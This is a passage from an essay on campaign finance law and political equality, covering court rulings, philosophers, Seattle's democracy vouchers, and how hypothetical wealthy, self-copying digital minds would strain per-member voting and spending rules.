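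The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in *Bowman v. United Kingdom* (1998). Phyllis Bowman, an anti-abortion campaigner, had distributed leaflets about candidates' views, and British law let an unauthorised person spend only £5 on promoting a candidate in a constituency. The court accepted that securing equality between candidates was a legitimate aim, but held that the £5 limit was a complete barrier to publishing such leaflets. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the court upheld, by 9 votes to 8, a ban on all paid political advertising on television and radio. The ban stopped rich groups from buying airtime on the most powerful medium, and campaigners could still use newspapers, leaflets and the internet.

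These rulings allow a legislature to protect equal influence but don't require it to. They also show that limits can be so low that they silence people who have little, or so high that they leave the rich with an overwhelming advantage.

### Rawls and the philosophers

Rawls called *Buckley* "profoundly dismaying" (Dotan 2004, *Campaign Finance Reform and the Social Inequality Paradox*). In his 1981 lecture, he argued that the Court had missed why spending limits mattered: they help secure the fair value of the political liberties. The Court already required constituencies of equal size so that votes would carry equal weight, and he thought it made little sense to then forbid Congress to make the rest of the process fair. In his view, no basic liberty is absolute, and each has to be adjusted to fit with the others.

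Rawls set three conditions for acceptable limits. The limits must not restrict the content of speech. They must not place undue burdens on any political group, and must affect all groups equitably. They must also be a rational way of securing fair value, and a limit fails this condition once people know of a much less restrictive measure that would work as well. He thought a ban on large contributions would not unduly burden the rich.

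A $1,000 ceiling for every member of the example polity would probably satisfy the first two conditions. A ban on advertisements against wealth caps would fail the first. If digital minds were members, a ceiling that applied only to them would be hard to reconcile with the second, because it would restrict a digital mind with $50 but not a human millionaire. The third condition makes any ceiling provisional, because public funding of campaigns might achieve as much without limiting anyone's speech.

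Ronald Dworkin, in *The Curse of American Politics* (1996), argued that citizens in a democracy both judge political arguments and take part in making them. People who can't get a hearing because others spend so much more lose their equal standing as participants, even if they remain free to judge. He did not think that everyone should have equal influence, an aim he had rejected in earlier work because it would also condemn the influence that people earn by being persuasive or admired. In that earlier work he objected to influence that came from unjust shares of wealth. That objection would not apply to a digital mind with a fairly earned fortune, but his 1996 argument would if the mind's spending kept others from getting a hearing.

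Joshua Cohen, in *Money, Politics, Political Equality* (2001), defended a stronger principle, that democracy requires equal opportunity for political influence as well as equal votes. He objected that the Court focuses too much on citizens as an audience that needs information and too little on their interest in influencing the outcome themselves. On this view, well-informed humans who only listened to excellent debates between digital minds would still lack an important opportunity to influence the outcome.

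Dotan thinks liberal societies tolerate large gaps in wealth because markets are efficient, but that this is fair only if citizens can vote as equals to redistribute the results. If rich people can use their wealth to control that vote, they can prevent the redistribution that would reduce inequality. He calls this the "social inequality paradox" and thinks judges should correct it, as they corrected unequal constituencies. The argument applies especially well where digital minds hold half of all wealth, since the main political question would probably be how much of it to share. It doesn't depend on whether they gained their wealth fairly. But it assumes that the poor would redistribute if they had equal influence, and they might not.

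The philosopher Ryan Pevnick and others doubt that equality justifies limits on campaign money. A common objection, which Alito raised in Davis, is that it seems arbitrary to restrict only money when fame, free time and eloquence also give people unequal influence. Rawls's test partly answers this, since it permits gaps that come from talent or motivation. But a celebrity's influence often has little to do with talent or class, and the test doesn't settle what to do about it.

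Another objection is that advertising only persuades. Voters who hear a hundred advertisements for one candidate can still vote for the other, so a rich advertiser does not rule them as a dictator would. Evidence that advertising changes few votes in general elections supports the objection, though that evidence is weaker for primaries and local contests. The objection is less convincing where money decides which candidates and issues voters hear about, which was Rawls's main concern.

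Critics also distrust the legislators who set the limits. Incumbents are already well known, so they might choose a spending ceiling too low for challengers to catch up. The plaintiffs in Buckley made a similar argument against contribution limits, but the justices found no evidence that those limits favoured incumbents, and thought they might even help challengers, because incumbents attract more large gifts. A ceiling on total spending might favour incumbents more, and a legislature that feared digital minds would have an extra reason to set it too low.

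The legal scholar David Strauss argued in *Corruption, Equality, and Campaign Finance Reform* (1994) that much of the worry about corruption is really a worry about inequality. If everyone had the same amount to give, politicians who followed the money would be following public opinion, much as they do when they follow votes. This would explain why non-lawyers call a rich donor's access corrupt, although the Supreme Court does not.

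### A rich mind that corrupts no one

Suppose a digital mind in the example polity sincerely believes that a wealth cap would harm everyone. It spends $10 million on advertisements against candidates who support the cap, puts its name on every advertisement, and never contacts a politician. Whether a court would let a legislature limit this spending depends on which reason for limits the court accepts.

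| Reason for the limit | Does it reach the $10 million? |
| --- | --- |
| Preventing deals between donors and officials | No, because there is no deal |
| Preventing gratitude and special access | Only if the winners treat the mind as a patron |
| Preventing distortion by corporate wealth (Austin) | Only if it spends through a company |
| Protecting equal influence (Harper) | Yes |
| Keeping redistribution under equal control (Dotan) | Yes, and most clearly in this case |

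One could try a broader idea of corruption, such as Lawrence Lessig's. He argued in *Republic, Lost* (2011) that Congress is corrupt when its members depend on funders instead of on the people alone, even if nobody makes a deal. His argument would apply to the 100 digital minds if no candidate could win without the support of some of them. But it would apply because a few funders had more influence than everyone else, so Strauss would say that this is the equality rationale again.

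The equality rationale doesn't require anyone to decide whether a digital mind is conscious, honest or well-meaning. If the mind is a member of the demos, its spending limit should be the same as everyone else's. If it is an outside owner, the rationale still protects the human members from its money but doesn't entitle it to an equal allowance. If it is an instrument, the limit has to apply to its owner. The anti-corruption rationale works best against a mind that plans to bribe someone, but a mind that understood the law wouldn't need to bribe anyone.

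### Where the money goes instead

The justices in Buckley expected contribution limits to push rich donors towards spending directly on speech. They took this as a reason to uphold the limits, since donors would lose little freedom. Critics expected the limits to fail because of the same effect. In a 2003 ruling that Dotan quotes, the Court observed that "Money, like water will always find an outlet".

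The history of American limits partly supports this. After 1976, donors gave more through political action committees. Groups avoided the rules on election advertising by praising or attacking candidates without using phrases such as "vote for". Wealthy people and companies gave unlimited sums to parties for purposes that the law did not count as supporting a candidate. Congress banned those gifts in 2002, and after 2010 much of the money went to super PACs. The 2026 ruling may draw some of it back to the parties. Campaigns & Elections reports that parties can get candidates' cheaper advertising rates when they coordinate with them, and that Republican committees, which had over $125 million more than the Democrats, expected to gain most.

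Displacement makes limits less effective, but they can still reduce inequality of influence, because the displaced money may buy less influence elsewhere. Suppose everyone in the example polity plans to spend 1% of their wealth on elections, so that each group spends $1 billion, and the legislature then imposes the $1,000 ceiling. Humans are unaffected, because they each planned to spend exactly $1,000. The digital minds can spend only $100,000 in total, and move the other $999.9 million into lobbying and buying media companies. If a dollar there has a quarter of the influence that it has in elections, their share of all influence falls from 50% to 20%. If it has the same influence, their share stays at 50%. The quarter is an invented figure, and nobody has a reliable way to measure the real one.

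The ceiling would also be less effective against owners who already had other means of influence. Newspapers need an exemption from limits on election spending, as they had in Buckley and Austin, or the state would be limiting journalism. A digital mind could buy a newspaper and publish its case against the wealth cap every day. A ban on political advertising that covers only television and radio has a similar gap. In 2013 the European judges thought the internet lacked the impact of broadcasting, which is much harder to believe now.

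A legislature could extend its limits to lobbying, newspapers and online platforms, but each extension would further restrict ordinary political activity. If the law counted the value of newspaper space as election spending, it might stop Ruth from buying the back page, but it might also require the editor to reject the letters Ellen writes.

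## Public funding and democracy vouchers

A state can give less wealthy people money to spend on politics instead of limiting what rich people spend. If that secured the fair value of political liberties just as well, Rawls would think spending limits unjustified. In *Buckley*, the US Supreme Court upheld public funding for candidates who choose to take it. But public funding may not be enough if the rich can still spend thousands of times more.

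### Grants and matching funds

Most states that fund politics pay parties directly, and Destri (2022), in *No Money, No Party*, puts the share of countries that do so at 69.2%. The state usually pays each party above a legal threshold, such as a minimum share of the vote, according to its results. Germany bases payments partly on votes and partly on the small donations and membership fees a party collects, and never gives a party more than it raises itself. Grants based on votes favour parties that have already done well, and a party that can rely on them needs its members less. Destri supports public funding because she thinks parties are the best organisers of campaigns, but she prefers vouchers partly because they could make parties more democratic internally.

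Since 1976, US presidential nominees have been able to take a public grant for the general election if they agree to raise no private money for that campaign and to spend no more than the grant. In 2008 John McCain accepted $84 million. Barack Obama refused, and raised about $150 million in September alone. No major-party nominee has taken the grant since, because it is now worth much less than the private money a candidate would have to give up.

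Matching funds multiply small donations. New York City matches the first $250 that each resident gives a candidate for mayor at 8 to 1, so a $10 donation brings the candidate another $80. In return, the candidate must accept a spending limit and a lower limit on private contributions. New York State introduced a separate scheme for the 2024 elections to its legislature. It pays 12 to 1 on the first $50 from a resident of the district, 9 to 1 on the next $100 and 8 to 1 on the next $100, so a $250 donation brings the candidate $2,550 in total. If a donor gives more than $250, the state matches none of it. The state caps the public money each candidate can receive but doesn't limit total spending.

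Matching gives candidates a reason to ask ordinary people for money. But people have to give their own money to be matched, so it doesn't help those with none to spare. Democracy vouchers remove that requirement by giving each member a publicly funded credit of fixed value that they may assign to a candidate.

| Method | Who directs the public money | What the recipient accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
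| German party funding | Voters, members and small donors | A total no larger than the party's own income |
| US presidential grant | The law | No private money for the general election |
| New York City matching | Residents who give their own money | A spending limit and lower contribution limits |
| New York State matching | District residents who give up to $250 | A cap on the public money, but no spending limit |
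| Seattle vouchers | Any eligible resident | A spending limit and lower contribution limits |

### Voting with Dollars

The legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and Ian Ayres proposed vouchers for all US federal elections in *Voting with Dollars* (2002). Every registered voter would get $50 in "Patriot dollars" per election cycle, with $25 for presidential candidates, $15 for Senate candidates and $10 for House candidates. Voters could also give the money to parties and interest groups. If 100 million people used their vouchers, they would direct $5 billion.

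Candidates could still take private money, but only through what Ackerman and Ayres call a secret donation booth:

1. The donor sends the gift to a blind trust run by the election commission and names the candidate.
2. For a few days, the donor can secretly cancel the gift.
3. The trust passes the candidate's money on in instalments of varying size, so that no single gift shows up in the total.
4. The donor can tell the candidate about the gift, but so can someone who gave nothing or cancelled.

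Ackerman and Ayres compare the booth to the secret ballot, which made votes much harder to buy because buyers could no longer check how people had voted. They would raise contribution limits a great deal, reasoning that a candidate won't do favours for a gift that may never have been made. Chile let donors give through its electoral service on similar terms from 2003, but abolished the arrangement in 2016 after scandals over corporate money in politics.

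The donation booth might work badly for digital minds. A candidate can't check whether a human donor is lying, but a digital mind might be able to open its records and prove that it gave $10 million and never cancelled the donation. If there were only 100 very rich donors, a candidate could also guess a good deal about who gave from the total. And the booth can't hide an independent expenditure, because anyone who buys an advertisement can show the candidate the invoice.

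A donation booth that kept donors perfectly anonymous would address corruption but not inequality, because an anonymous $10 million donation buys as many advertisements as a public one. Ackerman and Ayres foresaw that private money might overwhelm the vouchers, and wanted the election commission to issue more vouchers if it did.

The legal scholar Richard Hasen would limit private money directly. In *Clipping Coupons for Democracy* (1996), he proposed giving each voter $100 in vouchers and banning almost all other money from federal campaigns. In *Plutocrats United* (2016), he kept the $100 voucher but allowed each person to give or spend up to $25,000 on any one federal election and $500,000 on all of them over two years. Under the $500,000 limit, the 100 digital minds of the example polity could together spend $50 million, against $100 million in vouchers. Both plans depend on the Supreme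 Court accepting the equality rationale, which it still rejects.

### Seattle's programme

Seattle voters approved the first voucher programme in 2015, and it began in 2017. In a regular election year, each registered voter automatically gets four $25 vouchers, and lawful permanent residents, who cannot vote, can apply for them. Residents can give all four to one candidate or divide them, and can return them by post, online or through a campaign worker. Only candidates for city office can receive them. According to Ballotpedia's *Seattle, Washington, Proposition 1, Democracy Voucher Program Property Tax Renewal Measure*, the city publishes the name of each voucher donor and the candidate they chose, whereas a secret donation booth would hide that information.

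A candidate must first show some public support. Sightline Institute (2015) reported that the original initiative required a candidate for mayor to collect contributions of at least $10 from 600 residents. Candidates must also accept limits on contributions and total spending and attend at least three debates before each election. According to the Seattle Ethics and Elections Commission's *2026 Toolkit*, a candidate who faces opposing spending above their own limit can apply for release from these rules.

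The table gives the amounts in the Seattle Ethics and Elections Commission's *Democracy Voucher Program 2025 Annual Report*.

| Year | Set aside for candidates | Paid out | Share used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | $3.0 million | $1.1 million | 38% |
| 2019 | $4.2 million | $2.5 million | 58% |
| 2021 | $6.8 million | $3.4 million | 50% |
| 2023 | $5.3 million | $2.3 million | 44% |
| 2024 (special election) | $1.8 million | $0.8 million | 43% |
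| 2025 | $9.0 million | $3.7 million | 41% |

These percentages make participation look higher than it was. In 2025 the city sent out about 517,000 packets with a face value of almost $52 million, and 45,773 residents (about 9%) returned any vouchers. The city had set aside $9 million because it expected most people not to use theirs. Administration cost another $1.9 million that year, or about 52 cents for every dollar that reached a candidate. Spending limits restrict how many vouchers a campaign can cash, as Bolts' *Seattle Renews Its Unique Approach to Public Campaign Financing* points out, so a popular candidate may have to stop cashing them while supporters still have some to give.

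In August 2025 voters renewed the programme for ten years, by 59% to 41%. The new property tax costs the owner of an $800,000 home about $12 a year and should raise about $45 million in total. Axios' *Seattle to vote on renewing Democracy Voucher Program* (2025) quotes an opponent, the radio host Ari Hoffman, who saw low use as a sign of public indifference, since fewer than 5% of residents had used their vouchers in 2023. The sociologists Jennifer Heerwig and Brian McCabe replied that even fewer people gave to candidates before the vouchers existed.

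That year's race for mayor tested the programme against outside money. By July both main candidates, the incumbent Bruce Harrell and the community organiser Katie Wilson, had reached the $450,000 limit for the primary, according to Cascade PBS's *Elections 2025* (2025). By October a political action committee backing Harrell, whose donors included estate agents and builders, had raised over $1 million, while one backing Wilson had raised about $86,000, according to Axios (2025). The Seattle Ethics and Elections Commission (2025) released both candidates from the spending limit on 2 October. PubliCola reported that Harrell's allies eventually raised just over $1.8 million. Wilson still won, and was fewer than 2,000 votes ahead when Harrell conceded, according to Bloomberg Government's *Seattle Progressive Ousts Moderate Mayor After Nailbiter Race* (2025).

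In Seattle's 2026 special election for one council district, residents got two $50 vouchers instead of four worth $25 each. By early September, 2,982 of them had returned vouchers and candidates had received $268,850, according to the Seattle Ethics and Elections Commission's *Democracy Voucher Program Update* (2026). One finalist, Nilu Jenks, had already received as much voucher money as the rules allowed. The city released her from the spending limit so she could raise private money. She could still collect vouchers, but only "as a sign of support", according to the commission's *Participating Candidates*.

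### What the vouchers changed

Griffith and Noonen (2022), in *The effects of public campaign funding*, estimated the programme's effects by comparing Seattle's city council races before and after the vouchers with races over the same period in the next six largest cities in Washington and in the largest cities in California. Because donations might have risen everywhere, they count only the extra rise in Seattle as the effect of the programme.

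Researchers at the University of Washington found that Seattle's democracy voucher programme raised total contributions by 53% and the number of donors by 350% over the 2017 and 2019 elections. The increase in contributions came to about $31,000 per race for every 100,000 people (University of Washington, 2022). The number of candidates rose by 86%, and incumbents won much less often.

Vouchers might replace private money. If residents assigned $100,000 in vouchers and other donors gave $40,000 less as a result, candidates would gain only $60,000. Griffith and Noonen's best estimates suggest that moderate to substantial replacement did happen, but they are too imprecise to rule out none at all. Their study also includes only one city with vouchers, Seattle, which had changed other rules at about the same time. In 2015 it began electing most of its council by district instead of citywide,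 which could have encouraged more people to run. The rise in donors is harder to explain that way because it is so large.

Vouchers can increase the number of donors without making donors more representative. Yorgason (2024), in *Campaign Finance Vouchers Do Not Expand the Diversity of Donors*, followed 146,626 people who stayed registered in Seattle through nine city elections from 2005 to 2021. Giving rose in every group, but most among those already more likely to give, namely richer, whiter, older and more Democratic people and more regular voters. For every 100 new donors in the second-lowest tenth by income, there were about 117 in the second-highest tenth. The gap between rich and poor persisted among people who voted often.

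An earlier study by McCabe and Heerwig concluded that vouchers made the donor pool more equal, because people who used vouchers were less wealthy than people who gave cash in the same year. Yorgason suggests that this difference arose partly because poorer people who would have given cash switched to vouchers while richer donors kept giving cash. Her method is better for judging what the programme changed, because it compares the same people before and after. But she also found that any one large donor had less influence than before.

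Reminding people about the vouchers doesn't seem to close the participation gap. Henderson and Han ran a field experiment on outreach to voucher holders (*If We Build It, Only Some Will Come*), and Yorgason reports that the outreach mostly mobilised the groups that already took part.

Rawls's test allows unequal influence that comes from unequal motivation, so he might not object if people had no interest in the council. But he also expected politically active people to come more or less equally from all parts of society. Seattle made donating free and the rich still gave more often, which suggests that time, knowledge or confidence also matters. If digital minds were members, they would probably use every voucher they got, because a task that takes a busy person an evening would take them seconds.

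### When a rival can always spend more

A state that offers a fixed grant has to guess how much a candidate will need. If the grant is too small, serious candidates will refuse it, as presidential nominees now do, and if it is too large, the state wastes money on races that nobody contests. Arizona tried to solve this with a trigger for extra funding. Under a law that voters approved in 1998, candidates who gathered enough $5 contributions and gave up private money received an initial grant. If a privately funded rival and the independent groups backing that rival together spent more than the grant, the state paid the publicly funded candidate almost a dollar for each extra dollar, up to a total of three times the original grant.

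In *Arizona Free Enterprise Club's Freedom Club PAC v. Bennett* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down the trigger by 5 votes to 4. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned, as the Court had in *Davis*, that the trigger burdened free speech because candidates might decide not to spend if doing so would bring money to their opponents. A candidate facing two publicly funded opponents would set off payments to both. The burden was heavier for independent groups, which could not avoid it by taking public money themselves. Roberts held that making candidates' resources more equal could not justify the burden.

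Justice Kagan replied in dissent that the law silenced nobody and paid for more speech. It let publicly funded candidates respond, and she thought a speaker had no right to go unanswered. She also argued that public funding prevents corruption by freeing candidates from donors, and that the trigger made public funding workable by setting grants at the right size.

The ruling left fixed grants, matching of small donations and vouchers lawful, but a state can no longer promise a candidate more public money in response to a rival's spending. Seattle's rule for candidates facing heavy opposition spending is therefore weaker than Arizona's was. It lets them raise more private money but gives them no extra public money, so a candidate running against a billionaire has to look for other rich donors.

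Suppose a candidate in the example polity gets a $1 million grant and a digital mind spends $10 million on the opponent. Without a trigger, the opponent has a ten-to-one spending advantage. Arizona's trigger would narrow it to about three to one. A trigger with no upper limit would eliminate it, and might cost very little, because a digital mind that expected the state to cancel out its spending would have little reason to spend. Roberts objected to this deterrent effect. The deterrent would work only while the state could afford to match the spending, and the digital minds together are much richer than the state. One of them could also spend $100 million on a hopeless candidate just to make the treasury pay the other side $100 million.

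### A floor without a ceiling

Suppose the example polity gives each member a $100 voucher, and copying a digital mind doesn't create a new voucher holder. The million humans would have $100 million to assign, and the digital minds, if they were members, would add $10,000. The vouchers would cost about 1% of the $10 billion a year that the 5% levy on all wealth raises.

To match the humans' vouchers, the digital minds would each have to spend $1 million, or 0.1% of their wealth. At a return of 5% a year, each would earn that back in about a week. If only 9% of humans used their vouchers, as in Seattle in 2025, the voucher total would fall to $9 million, and the digital minds could match it by spending $90,000 each.

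| Share of wealth the digital minds spend | Total | Voucher each human would need to match it | Cost as a share of annual revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $100 million | $100 | 1% |
| 1% | $1 billion | $1,000 | 10% |
| 5% (one year's return) | $5 billion | $5,000 | 50% |
| 10% | $10 billion | $10,000 | 100% |

A defender of floors would say that matching is unnecessary. A candidate needs enough money to become known, and after that each extra dollar probably helps less. Wilson won in Seattle although her opponent's allies were much richer. In the same year, Zohran Mamdani won New York's Democratic mayoral primary with the help of matched small donations, although a super PAC spent over $20 million supporting his main rival. On this view, $100 million in vouchers could pay for a strong campaign for a wealth cap, whatever the digital minds spent against it. Dworkin's worry that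 people with less money cannot get a hearing would then mostly disappear.

Both examples come from cities where the richer side spent several times as much as the other. Nobody has seen an election in which one side could spend a hundred times as much. At that scale, the price of attention would probably rise. Suppose that television has 1,000 advertising slots before an election, and that campaigns spend all their money on them. If humans and digital minds each spend $100 million, each side gets 500 slots. If the digital minds spend $1 billion instead, the price of a slot rises from $200,000 to $1.1 million, and the humans' $100 million in vouchers buys only about 91 slots, about four fifths fewer than before.

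A state could avoid this by giving out the scarce resource itself, such as airtime. British broadcasters give qualifying parties free broadcasts, and the law bars parties from buying more time on television or radio. The free airtime keeps its value only because no party can buy more.

Rawls's test is also harder to satisfy than Dworkin's. If a digital mind spent 0.1% of its wealth, it would have $1,000,100 to spend on the wealth cap, while a human who cared equally about the cap would have $100. The human could be heard, but money would still give the digital mind far more opportunity to influence the result. The two positions are also unequal under Cohen's principle of equal opportunity for influence. They would be roughly equal only if extra spending stopped mattering soon after the floor, and the evidence from elections between humans is too limited to show that.

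Vouchers could nonetheless make a ceiling fairer. The dissenting judges in *Harper* complained that citizens who obeyed Canada's limit could not afford a $425,000 advertisement in the national newspapers. If people could give vouchers to associations, as Ackerman, Ayres and Hasen proposed, 4,250 people giving $100 each could pay for that advertisement. Under the $1,000 ceiling on private spending, the digital minds could spend $100,000 in private money, while the humans would have $100 million in vouchers even if they spent none of their own money.

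Seattle's vouchers are narrower because they can go only to candidates. Ellen could give all four of hers to someone who promised to keep the hospital open, but she couldn't use them to commission a survey of patients, answer Ruth's advertisement, or get lunch with the councillor after the election.

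## Per-member limits and entitlements when minds can be copied

Seattle's vouchers, the $3,500 cap on giving to a candidate and the principle of one person, one vote all set the same amount for each member. A group's total is that amount multiplied by its number of members, so these rules restrain a group only if it can't easily add members.

A human who wanted a second vote could have a child, but would have to pay for eighteen years of upbringing, and the child might then vote the other way. A digital mind could copy itself for the price of the hardware, and the copy would start out with the same opinions. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies will have to modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

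### A lineage of ten thousand

Suppose each of the 100 digital minds in the example polity makes 9,999 copies of itself and divides its $1 billion equally among the whole lineage, meaning itself and all its copies. The polity now has a million digital minds with $100,000 each, which is exactly what each human has. Nobody is richer than anyone else, and Robeyns's $10 million wealth cap would take nothing from anybody. If the digital minds are members of the polity, the per-member rules now work like this:

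| | Before copying | After copying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital minds' share of the votes | 0.01% | 50% |
| Most they can give one candidate, at $3,500 each | $350,000 | $3.5 billion |
| Most they can spend on campaigns, at $1,000 each | $100,000 | $1 billion |
| Their share of the vouchers | 0.01% | 50% |
| Each member's voucher, from a fixed budget of $100 million | $100 | $50 |

The humans could also give $3.5 billion, but the digital minds might need agreement among only 100 lineages to give theirs. If 9% of humans used their vouchers, as in Seattle in 2025, and every digital mind did, the digital minds would direct about 92% of the voucher money that candidates received. In an assembly chosen by lot, each copy would give its lineage another chance of selection.

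A lineage with $1 billion could probably afford to support 10,000 copies without any of them needing a job. If each copy lived on $5,000 a year, together they would cost $50 million a year, which is what $1 billion earns at 5%. They could reduce that cost by running slowly between elections.

If digital minds own property without being members, copying them creates no new votes or vouchers, but each copy can donate up to any per-donor contribution limit. If they are instruments, their owner has one contribution limit however many copies there are, provided the law can trace each donation back to the owner.

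### Splitting and diminishing returns

Copying also makes it easy to divide a fortune, which gets around diminishing returns to wealth. If influence is again proportional to wealth raised to a power *a*, then *n* copies with the same aims and equal shares of a fortune *W* have a combined influence of

*n* × (*W*/*n*)^*a* = *n*^(1 − *a*) × *W*^*a*.

Splitting therefore multiplies influence by *n*^(1 − *a*). With 10,000 copies, influence grows 1,000-fold if *a* is 0.25 and 100-fold if *a* is 0.5. A 100-fold increase is enough to raise the digital minds' share of all influence from 1% to 50%. Splitting has no effect on influence if *a* is 1 and reduces it if *a* is above 1.

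A lineage could also grow past 10,000 members. If each lineage grew to 100,000, every digital mind would have $10,000, a tenth of what a human has. With *a* at 0.5, the digital minds would still hold about 76% of all influence. Policies meant to help the poorest members, such as a wealth tax that funds equal dividends, would then transfer money from humans to digital minds.

### What votes are for

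Perhaps this isn't unfair. If the million digital minds are separate persons with lives of their own, they make up half the members, and Rawls's guarantee seems to entitle them to about half the influence. Nobody takes votes away from a religious community because its members have large families and tend to agree.

The philosopher Jeff Sebo, interviewed in *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, thinks the right way to allocate votes among copies depends on what voting is for. One purpose might be to find the truth by gathering many different perspectives, and copies that reason identically add little to this. If 101 voters each have a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right about 98% of the time when they judge independently, but only 60% of the time when they are exact copies who all make the same mistakes.

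Voting might instead serve to count preferences, because preferences ought to decide the outcome. Sebo says that it then wouldn't matter if many minds reasoned in exactly the same way. A bloc of copies might be worrying, as any tyrannical majority is, but it would still be entitled to win. Rawls's guarantee concerns each citizen's opportunity rather than the quality of decisions, so it fits better with counting preferences. Anyone who wants to discount copies' votes therefore needs a reason to think that the copies aren't separate citizens, or that their creator gained unfair power by making them.

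It may be unclear how many digital minds there are. In *AI and Democracy* (2024), Schwitzgebel asks how to count entities that do some of their thinking on a shared central server and the rest in many different places. He also asks whether an AI system that might be sentient should get a fraction of a vote proportional to the probability that it is. Sebo worries that unequal weights could produce hierarchies in which humans and AI systems each rate their own kind more highly.

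### Voting rules that ignore extra names

A legislature might hope to avoid the problem of counting by choosing a false-name-proof voting rule, which nobody can exploit with extra identities. Suppose the hospital stays open unless every ballot favours closing it. Ruth's one vote is enough to keep it open, so she gains nothing from a second, and people who want it closed can't outvote her by casting extra ballots.

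But this rule strongly favours keeping the hospital open, and *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) proves that some such bias is unavoidable. If voters may rank the options in any order, no false-name-proof rule can treat all the options alike while ensuring that voting never leaves a voter worse off. A false-name-proof rule that ensures this must also treat all voters alike, so it couldn't give registered humans heavier votes.

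Under a unanimity rule, one digital mind could block a wealth cap without making any copies. A polity that wants majority rule therefore has to decide who counts as a separate voter.

### One entitlement for each lineage

Shulman and Bostrom ask what humans would do if they could make exact duplicates of themselves. They expect constitutions would change so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". For instance, a person who made copies might have to share their voting power with them. They argue that if we would accept such a rule for humans, we may apply it to digital minds.

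In the example polity, each lineage of 10,000 would have one vote and one $3,500 contribution allowance, as its founder had before. If the copies divided these equally, each would have a ten-thousandth of a vote and could give a candidate 35 cents. If the shares were made equal again whenever a copy made further copies, one copy could dilute its siblings' shares by multiplying. It would be fairer for each mind to divide only its own share, so that if a copy with half a vote made another copy, each would have a quarter.

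Bostrom and Shulman offer a reason for sharing rights and responsibilities in this way. We hold people responsible for what they did decades ago, and two copies made yesterday may be more alike than a person and their younger self.

A digital mind could get around the rule by making allies that are not exact copies. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Strange Intelligence*, points out that systems of individual rights depend on stable persons to count. In *New in Draft*, an excerpt from that paper, he describes ways to create an AI person, from duplicating an adult to raising an infant that blends its parents' initial settings with random variation. In between, parents might choose a half-grown mind from a library and adjust it. A founder could train 9,999 "children" to share its politics and claim that none was a copy. A broader definition of lineage would cover them, but it might be far too broad.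 If all 100 digital minds descended from one company's model, they might have to share a single vote.

The rule would also treat copies unjustly once they had become different people. Schwitzgebel imagines an AI person, Shriya, who duplicates herself. Shriya-1 works as a scientist while Shriya-2 stays home with an infant, and they soon begin to diverge. If Shriya-2 can't vote, she isn't fully equal to Shriya-1. Giving each half a vote would treat them equally, but both would count for less than their neighbours because of a decision Shriya-2 never made. An enemy could also steal a copy of someone's mind and run it 1,000 times to dilute the victim's vote, so the rule should count only copies the original agreed to make.

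### Limits and waiting periods

A polity could instead give every copy full rights but limit how many are made. Shulman and Bostrom think that if humans could have a baby every few minutes, governments would restrict births, perhaps by issuing a limited number of permits or making parents post a bond large enough to meet each child's needs. A bond would protect the welfare budget but would hardly slow a rich lineage. In the example polity, every copy already comes with $100,000, so a lineage could use that money to post any bond below that sum.

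Schwitzgebel imagines a wealthy "Robo-Elon" who creates a million duplicates just in time to register for an election. A seven-year waiting period, which he calls typical for immigrants seeking citizenship, would prevent this, but he thinks political chaos could still follow after a few elections. He also considers limiting each AI person to one copy of itself a year, but notes that the AI population could still grow about a thousandfold in a decade. At that rate, the example polity's 100 digital minds would outnumber its million humans in the fourteenth year. With both rules, digital voters would outnumber human voters in the twenty-first.

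Schwitzgebel's stricter suggestion is to impose humanlike costs and delays on AI reproduction so that digital minds would fit existing institutions. He admits that digital minds might find the restriction unnecessary.

Any limit on creation would be hard to enforce, because a digital mind could make copies secretly on its own computers. Bostrom and Shulman think that governments would need to monitor private hardware. They suggest using a digital inspector that would report any crime it found and then erase its memory of everything else. A lineage could also copy itself abroad and bring the copies in as immigrants. (Sebo's interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asks whether an American AI system copied to China would be a Chinese citizen.)

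The law would also need a rule for copies made illegally. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that it might limit their political power, even if they have the same moral status as other minds, to remove the incentive to make them. This might deter the creators, but it would punish the copies for something they didn't do. Many countries once denied inheritances to children born outside marriage, and have mostly stopped because the children had done nothing wrong.

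A waiting period is easier to justify than a permanent restriction because it ends and because people already accept one for immigrants and children. Copies would still have interests during the wait. Sebo distinguishes participants, who help make decisions, from stakeholders, whose interests participants must consider. A new copy could be a stakeholder during the waiting period and a participant afterward.

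### Weighting by dissimilarity

A polity could also give less weight to members who are nearly identical to others, whatever their origin. It might score the similarity of each pair of minds from 0 (entirely different) to 1 (identical), then divide each member's vote by the sum of their scores with everyone, including themselves. Ten thousand exact copies would each have a ten-thousandth of a vote, or one vote in total. If the copies diverged, their combined vote would rise.

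However, it would rise very slowly. If every pair of copies scored 0.5, all 10,000 would have about two votes between them, and if every pair scored only 0.01, they would have about 99. The same formula would give the million humans only about 100 votes between them if every pair of humans scored 0.01. To avoid this, the polity would have to treat the ordinary similarity between humans as zero, and digital minds might reasonably ask why it shouldn't count.

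A lineage could get around the formula by giving its copies different musical tastes, senses of humour and ways of talking while keeping their political aims the same. If officials looked only at political opinions instead, the government would be weighting votes by belief. Identical twins have never had to share a vote, yet members of a disciplined party or strict church would lose influence for agreeing with each other, and anyone who persuaded their neighbours would reduce the weight of their own vote and their neighbours' votes.

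### Donors under common control

Campaign finance law already has ways of dealing with donors who split their giving among several contributors. In the United States, all political committees set up by one company or union share a single contribution limit. It is also illegal to give money in another person's name, for example by paying employees back for their contributions. Congress banned contributions by children in 2002. The Supreme Court struck down the ban the next year, but children may still give only if the choice is their own and nobody gave them the money for that purpose.

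These rules depend on who controls the money, so they would apply to a digital mind that sent each copy $3,500 with instructions to pass it on to a candidate. They would be much less effective if it gave each copy $100,000 to live on and never mentioned politics, because the copies would want to support the same candidate anyway. Bostrom and Shulman think that institutions that assume people find it hard to coordinate, including campaign finance laws, may need revision. Penalties might not work either, since a copy that cared only about the shared cause might accept a fine or a prison sentence on the lineage's behalf. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that sanctions could target the group's goals or whoever created its members.

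A stricter rule could treat donors as one if they got their money from the same source. It would cover the whole lineage of copies, but if applied equally to humans, it would also make a billionaire's adult children share one allowance, even if they hadn't spoken for years.

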